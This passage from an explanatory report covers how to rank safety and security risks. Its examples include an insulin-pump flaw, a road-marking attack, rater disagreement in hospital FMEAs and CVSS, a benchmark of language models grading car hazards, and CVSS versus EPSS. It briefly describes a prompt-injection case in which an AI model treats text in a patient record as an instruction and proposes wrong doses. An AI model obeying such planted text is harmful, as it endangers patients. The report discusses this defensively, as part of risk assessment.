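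- **Glare.** A fleet of driverless cars fails to detect a pedestrian ahead in low sun 20 times a year. The cars hit five of these people, and on average one in ten of those hit dies.

The team first uses the ISO/SAE 21434 points and matrix, borrowing them for the two medical findings. It then estimates deaths per year, which requires guessing how often each attack will happen.

| Finding | Attack points | Risk value | Deaths per attack | Attacks per year (guess) | Deaths per year |
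|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 13 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Patient record | 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Road marking | 24 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Glare | None | None | – | – | 0.5 |

The pump and the patient record tie for first by risk value, the road marking is third, and the glare is unranked. The order by expected deaths is glare, pump, road marking, patient record.

The glare moves to the top because the security method applies only to attacks. A team that used this method alone would leave out the glare, the one problem that is already killing people. The pump drops to second only because the glare is now above it.

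Although the text is easy to write, the patient record falls from joint first to last because each record endangers only one patient and the clinician rejects most of the wrong doses. The risk value reflects neither fact. The road marking moves ahead of the patient record because one marking affects every vulnerable car that passes.

The second ranking seems more sensible, but it depends on guesses about attackers. The team can rely less on these guesses by calculating how many attacks each finding would need to match the 0.5 deaths a year from glare. The pump would need one attack every 20 years, the road marking five a year and the patient record 100 a year. Nobody can confidently rule out one attack on hospital pumps in 20 years, so the team should start on the pump and the glare at the same time, regardless of which has the higher estimate.

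The team should also measure how often clinicians accept dangerous doses. If busy clinicians accepted half of them instead of one in 20, the patient record would cause 0.2 deaths a year, as many as the pump. A blind test with deliberate errors would give a better figure. Until then, the team should not assume that the finding is minor because a clinician has to sign off.

### What a usable finding records

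If a red team reports only "critical: dose manipulation possible", the engineers have to guess the facts that determine the rank. The table gives an example of a useful record of the pump flaw, again with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeatability on the whole system | The pump delivered the false dose in 19 of 20 attempts, on the current software version |
| Access needed | A connection to the hospital network, no password and about a month of expert work |
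| Units affected at once | Twelve pumps in the test; probably every connected pump of this model |
| Safeguards passed | The network check accepted the command, the dose stayed below the pump's cap, and no alarm sounded |
| Worst credible injury | Death from low blood sugar within hours |
| Confidence | High for the change of dose; low for the number of pumps, because the team tested one network |

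The first entry has to describe the whole pump, because an attack that fools a model often fails against the complete product, as tests on production cars showed. If the red team could test only the model, it should say so, and the engineers should repeat the attack on a full device before relying on the rank.

The record should include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, because three successes in three attempts are much weaker evidence than 20 in 20.

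An attack that rarely succeeds can still cause harm if the attacker can easily try again. An attacker on the internet can make dozens of attempts in minutes, and a deceptive road marking gets another chance to work with every car that passes. Someone who has to open a pump's case beside a patient will probably get only one attempt. The record should therefore state whether the attacker can retry without anyone noticing.

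The "worst credible" injury is the worst one that could follow from what the testers achieved. If the pump's cap would have limited the false dose to a harmless amount, death is not credible unless the attacker can also defeat the cap. The testers should try to defeat it before they lower the severity rating. The FDA recommends testing for "vulnerability chaining", in which one attack combines several flaws. Coley and Chase advise scoring each flaw on its own, so two flaws that are deadly only in combination may each get a modest score. Recording which flaws work together prevents the team from postponing work on both.

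Coley and Chase also tell raters to focus on the underlying weakness more than on the particular attack. This advice is especially useful for AI because if engineers block the exact sentence that misled the assistant in the patient record, an attacker can rephrase it. A repair has to address the underlying weakness, which is that the assistant treats text in a record as an instruction.

### Whether a severe but difficult attack can wait

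A team with limited time can reasonably postpone the fix for a deadly attack that few people could carry out. In the example, time that engineers spend on the road marking delays their work on the glare, which kills someone every two years on average. The FDA allows manufacturers to defer a repair if the current risk is acceptable, but they have to state when the repair will come, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it, and how long it will take to reach them.

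A hurried repair can also hurt people. Suppose an update to 10,000 pumps stops the remote attack but contains a bug that causes one dangerous dose per 300,000 days of use. If all the pumps run every day, they will give about 12 dangerous doses a year. If one in 50 of those doses is fatal, the bug will cause about 0.24 deaths a year, slightly more than the 0.2 that the team expected from the attack. The FDA wants manufacturers to test their fixes and to avoid safeguards that add more risk than the original flaw. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) says that some software changes may require a new submission to the agency, which can add to the delay.

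The argument against waiting is that difficult attacks tend to become easier. The FDA warns that if a penetration tester can exploit a flaw in a device, attackers will probably become more able to do so over the device's lifetime. Tools improve and attackers copy each other, so the road-marking attack would stay difficult only until someone published the design.

Repairs also take time to reach users. Suppose the pump's manufacturer needs two months to prepare an update, and hospitals need another ten to install it on nearly all their pumps. If the manufacturer starts only after the first successful attack, some patients will remain exposed for another year. The FDA asks manufacturers to track both delays, and a team should know them before deciding that a finding can wait.

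Some older devices may never receive an update. Morgan Lewis notes that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not address devices with outdated hardware or software that manufacturers cannot patch. A hospital can disconnect such a device from its network or replace it.

Waiting is harder to justify for the pump than for the road marking, because an attacker could reach hundreds of patients remotely and the team can't rule out an attack in the next few years. By the standard the FDA applied to the pacemaker, the pump flaw is an uncontrolled risk, so the manufacturer should protect patients at once and distribute a fix within 60 days. Disconnecting the pumps from the network would give engineers time to test the fix properly, as long as nurses can still set the doses by hand.

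The repair for the road marking can reasonably wait for a scheduled update if the company's tests confirm that drivers correct 19 of 20 errors. The company could also make the cars slow down and alert the driver when the lane markings disagree with the map. It should set a date for the repair and agree in advance to bring it forward if anyone publishes the marking's design. If the company plans to offer the same software in a car without a driver, the repair should come first, because nobody will be able to correct the steering.

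## Tests of whether the rankings are consistent and predictive

Two teams that separately ranked the same AI errors would probably produce different lists, because each would make its own guesses about severity and likelihood. Researchers can measure this disagreement by having several people rate the same errors, and can check whether the ratings were accurate by comparing them with what happened later. Both tests are necessary because raters who share a mistaken belief can agree with each other and still be wrong.

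### Two hospital teams and one process

In 2009, two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff, and 14 took part (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an article for medical laboratories, summarises how the two analyses compared.

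| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The second team's total was nearly four times the first team's. The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the worst, so the hospitals would have spent money on different repairs. This disagreement matters more than the difference in totals, because scoring every failure proportionally higher would not change their order.

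The small overlap also suggests that both teams missed a great deal. The method that biologists use to count animals gives a total of

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures,

of which the teams together found 83. Differences in wording may have inflated that total. And with only one pair of teams, the study cannot show how large such disagreements usually are.

A team's ranking can also depend on how it combines its members' scores. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures ranked the same failures in different orders, and that individual members' scores varied considerably.

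Raters also disagree about the safety of AI outputs. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' answers about recovery from back surgery. The reliability of a single rater's patient safety scores was 0.246, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Most of the variation came from other sources, mainly disagreement between raters. A hospital that relied on one rater to find the most dangerous answers would often pick the wrong ones.

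### Security experts who disagree with themselves

CVSS is meant to give a security flaw the same score no matter who rates it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 196 people who use the system at work. Each rated four of eight real flaws from written descriptions.

The raters disagreed about basic facts. In one flaw, an attacker plants malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when someone opens the page. Under CVSS, raters record whether the attack needs a user to take part. Opening the page counts in the official examples, but only 58% of the raters answered that way. The raters also split roughly 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it, for all five flaws tested. Changing the scope answer alone would raise the insulin pump flaw's score from 5.3 to 6.1.

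Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity class. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed class. Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the raters had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

Wunder and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people used an older version of CVSS. The severity class they chose differed from the one in the US government's vulnerability database in 38% of ratings. These results are a reason to be cautious about the MITRE rubric pilots, where pairs of teams agreed on all three flaws they scored independently.

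### Language models and 3,000 car hazards

A language model can rate hazards much faster than a committee of engineers. To measure how well models do this, Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 hazard analyses from real car projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them (*SAFARI*, 2026). In every case the car produces unrequested drive force, but the road, the weather, the speeds, the people nearby and the distance to them vary.

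Certified safety engineers had already rated each case for severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine its ASIL grade. Two engineers, trained on the definitions and on difficult examples, then reviewed every case independently for the benchmark. They agreed about 90% of the time before a senior engineer settled their differences.

That is much better than the hospital teams managed, but the engineers had an easier task. They were checking existing entries about a single malfunction, whereas the hospital teams started with a blank page. The 90% also covers written descriptions as well as ratings, so agreement on the grades alone could be higher or lower. And agreement comes easily when one answer is very common. If 80% of cases were QM (no special safety requirement), two raters who assigned QM at random to 80% of cases would still agree about whether a case was QM

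0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The same imbalance makes accuracy a misleading measure of the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 cases are QM, 200 are ASIL A, 150 are ASIL B and 50 are ASIL C. A program that always answers "QM" would be right 60% of the time, although it would miss every hazard that needs attention.

Wu and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the model's answers with that grade that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that grade that the model finds. F1 combines them:

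F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "QM" has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 for QM, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 is zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

Each model received three solved examples. In half of the tests, it also had to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows results for three of the nine models.

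| Model | Written reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0.415 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.214 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 0.387 | 0.259 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 0.446 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | No | 0.237 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Yes | 0.533 | 0.247 |

The study's best macro-F1 (0.261) and best accuracy (0.533) came from different models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three other models, written reasoning raised accuracy but lowered macro-F1. This would happen if the models answered "QM" more often when they wrote out their reasoning.

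Across all nine models, the share of hazards graded A, B or C that the models rated QM rose from 14.9% without written reasoning to 41.0% with it. For grade C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Grading a hazard too high creates unnecessary work for the carmaker, but rating it QM may put a car on the road without the safeguards it needs. A carmaker should therefore not assume that a model is safer to rely on because it explains its ratings.

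Controllability was a main source of error. The best macro-F1 was 0.216 for controllability, compared with 0.514 for severity. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h, and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers' rating was C1, meaning nearly every driver could avoid the collision, which gives ASIL B. The model's rating was C3, meaning many could not, which gives ASIL D. A rough calculation that ignores the unwanted push from the motor supports the engineers' rating. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 17 metres, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 9, so the car stops with 7 metres to spare.

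Wu and colleagues also wrote a short set of fixed rules, such as rating any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist as S3. The rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating controllability, and better than five of them at assigning the final grade.

The models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 at naming the people at risk, but at most 0.20 at reproducing the engineers' account of how the accident would happen. In the paper's example, the model leaves out that the road runs downhill. The scenario as printed leaves this out too, so some of the low scores may be due to missing information.

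The benchmark covers only one malfunction, so it provides little evidence of how the models would rate a missed pedestrian or a faulty brake. Its scoring also assumes that the engineers' labels are correct. If the engineers expected too much of drivers, as Boeing did of pilots, a model that correctly disagreed with them would be marked wrong. Newer models may do better. For now, a carmaker could reasonably use a model to suggest hazards, but an engineer should check every hazard that the model dismisses.

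### Whether high scores pick out the flaws attackers use

Security flaws are good for testing predictions because researchers can see which ones attackers later use. Only about 6% of published flaws have been seen in an attack, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. CVSS scores measure severity and aren't meant to predict attacks, but 59% of the raters in the study by Wunder and colleagues used them to decide what to fix first.

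The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily from data such as published attack code, online discussion and observed attacks. EPSS does not consider how much damage an attack would do. Empirical Security, which develops the model, compares the two systems in *Introducing EPSS v4*.

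| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of repairs spent on exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS, with a cut-off chosen for similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

Picking half of all flaws at random would cover half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule does about 1.5 times as well as chance. By the same measure, EPSS does about 12 times as well as chance.

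An independent test gives a less clear result. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication and counted how many of the selected flaws the US government added to its list of exploited flaws in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Selected | Later listed as exploited | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
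|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 (possible range 3 to 9) | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 (possible range 1 to 5) | 3 |

Random selection would find about two of the 40 flaws and fewer than one of the 11. Both systems found more than that, and EPSS clearly outperformed the other in 2025. The 2026 results are too close to show which is better. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list.

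The ranges for CVSS come from ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws had a score of exactly 9.8, and only 1,678 places remained. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places by date of publication. With a different rule, they could have found as few as three exploited flaws or as many as nine. A team that ranks physical hazards in a few broad classes has the same problem whenever the top class contains more hazards than the team's engineers can work on.

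Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are more critical of EPSS. They compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers exploited ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before the government listed them. This is a fair objection to treating 0.5 as an alarm level, but a flaw can rank near the top with a much lower score. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, one flaw with a score of 0.035 was in the top 5%.

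For machines that can injure people, a low EPSS score is less reassuring. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared scoring systems on a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in substation equipment, because criminals can hardly make money from them. An attacker who wants to cause harm has other motives. The 30-day window also makes the risk look small. A score of 0.001, if it stayed constant, would amount to

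1 − (1 − 0.001)^(365/30) ≈ 1.2% a year.

EPSS covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so it gives no estimate for a camera that fails in glare, and usually none for a misleading road marking.

### Whether high ranks pick out injuries

Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' results with three years of incident reports about the two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed.

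The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly and to do moderate or serious harm, while the staff who reported incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year and recorded little or no harm. The correlations were 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and neither was statistically significant. There were too few incidents to prove that the scores were useless, and a true correlation of 0.77 would be strong. Hospital staff also leave many incidents unreported. The missed doses are the more convincing result, because teams cannot rank a failure they have not listed.

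Neither this study nor *SAFARI* tests whether ASIL grades or device makers' risk ranks predict injuries. The studies of AI device recalls compared recalls with clinical testing and product type, not with manufacturers' ranks. Testing the ranks against injuries would be difficult because a high rank leads engineers to add safeguards. Suppose hazards graded D would injure 100 people a year without safeguards and hazards graded A would injure five. If strict engineering prevents 99% of the D injuries and lighter engineering prevents half of the A injuries, the D hazards injure one person a year and the A hazards injure 2.5. A researcher who only counted injuries would conclude that the grades were in the wrong order.

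Checking each rating separately would be better. A C2 rating means analysts expect 90% to 99% of drivers to avert the harm. If the fault occurs 100 times on the road and 25 drivers crash, the rating was wrong, whatever the total number of injuries. Researchers could also look for injuries from hazards that analysts had rated QM or left out.

Databases of AI incidents could supply some of the outcomes. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the harm in each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). It draws on a classification from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that separates ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The tracker adds quantifiable criteria to make the scores more objective, but testing whether raters agree would require several people to score the same incidents.

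The tracker's scores describe harm that occurred, not harm that could have occurred, so engineers should not use them as the severity rating in a hazard analysis.

### What makes ratings better

Clear definitions seem to help if raters look at them. In the CVSS study, people who consulted the official documents while rating scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for correctness. This may be partly because careful people are more likely both to consult the documents and to rate well. Years of experience made no measurable difference, and about 30% of the participants had never read the documents. The 90% agreement in *SAFARI* followed training on definitions, but Wu and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.

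A good definition includes an observable boundary. "An injury that needs surgery" leaves much less room for argument than "serious injury." Raters must also understand the failure they are rating. *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an FMEA of a cancer treatment, found more agreement within one group of raters than when a second group joined them, and suggests spending more time explaining each failure. The difference may come from what medical physicists and radiation therapists each know about the work, so a team from only one profession might notice less even if its members agreed more.

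Raters should write down their scores before discussing them, because otherwise the most senior person may speak first and the others may follow. Ashley and Armitage prefer that the team agree on final scores through discussion, because members can then compare their reasons. The individual scores are still worth keeping, since hazards with widely spread scores need more evidence. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently and then settled their differences with the team, but nobody recorded how large the differences were.

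Averaging also helps. For the chatbots' answers about back surgery, the reliability of the safety ratings rose from 0.246 for one rater to 0.494 for the average of three. A standard formula predicts this rise for k independent raters who each have reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

By this formula, it would take ten raters to reach 0.75, and adding raters would not correct an error that they all share. Few companies can afford ten raters for every hazard. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical hospital FMEA already takes 96 hours of staff time, so a team might reserve extra raters for hazards that could kill.

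People agree more easily on broad risk bands than on exact scores. An abstract in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a medical physicists' conference, describes a team that sorted 81 steps of a treatment process into high, intermediate and low risk by average score. On review, the team wanted to move only ten steps (12%) to a different group. But its members had already seen the proposed groups, so this is weaker evidence than a second, independent sort would be.

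Bands also hide how unsure the raters are, while a range like the insulin pump's 0.2 to 20 injuries a year would show it. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's example, the CVSS result of "five of 40" looks firm, but it could have been anything from three to nine.

Any rating can go out of date. The EPSS score of one flaw in the study by Martinuz and Ceravolo rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, and the government listed the flaw as exploited less than two months later. Over the same weeks, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because a rating from a different organisation took precedence, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Cyentia found that half of the flaws that attackers eventually use are first attacked more than 139 days after publication, so a single rating at the start would come too early for many of them.

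The prediction model needs updating too. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on the company's measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data.

There is little evidence on re-rating physical hazards. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of 18 studies in children's hospital care, found four in which teams calculated new risk numbers after making improvements. In a fifth, the team calculated them by assuming the improvements were in place. A lower number calculated that way shows only that the team expects its repair to work. Repairs can fail, as when Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after an update that was supposed to prevent it. A team should therefore raise its rating again if the same failure recurs after a repair, and should add any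 incident missing from its original list.
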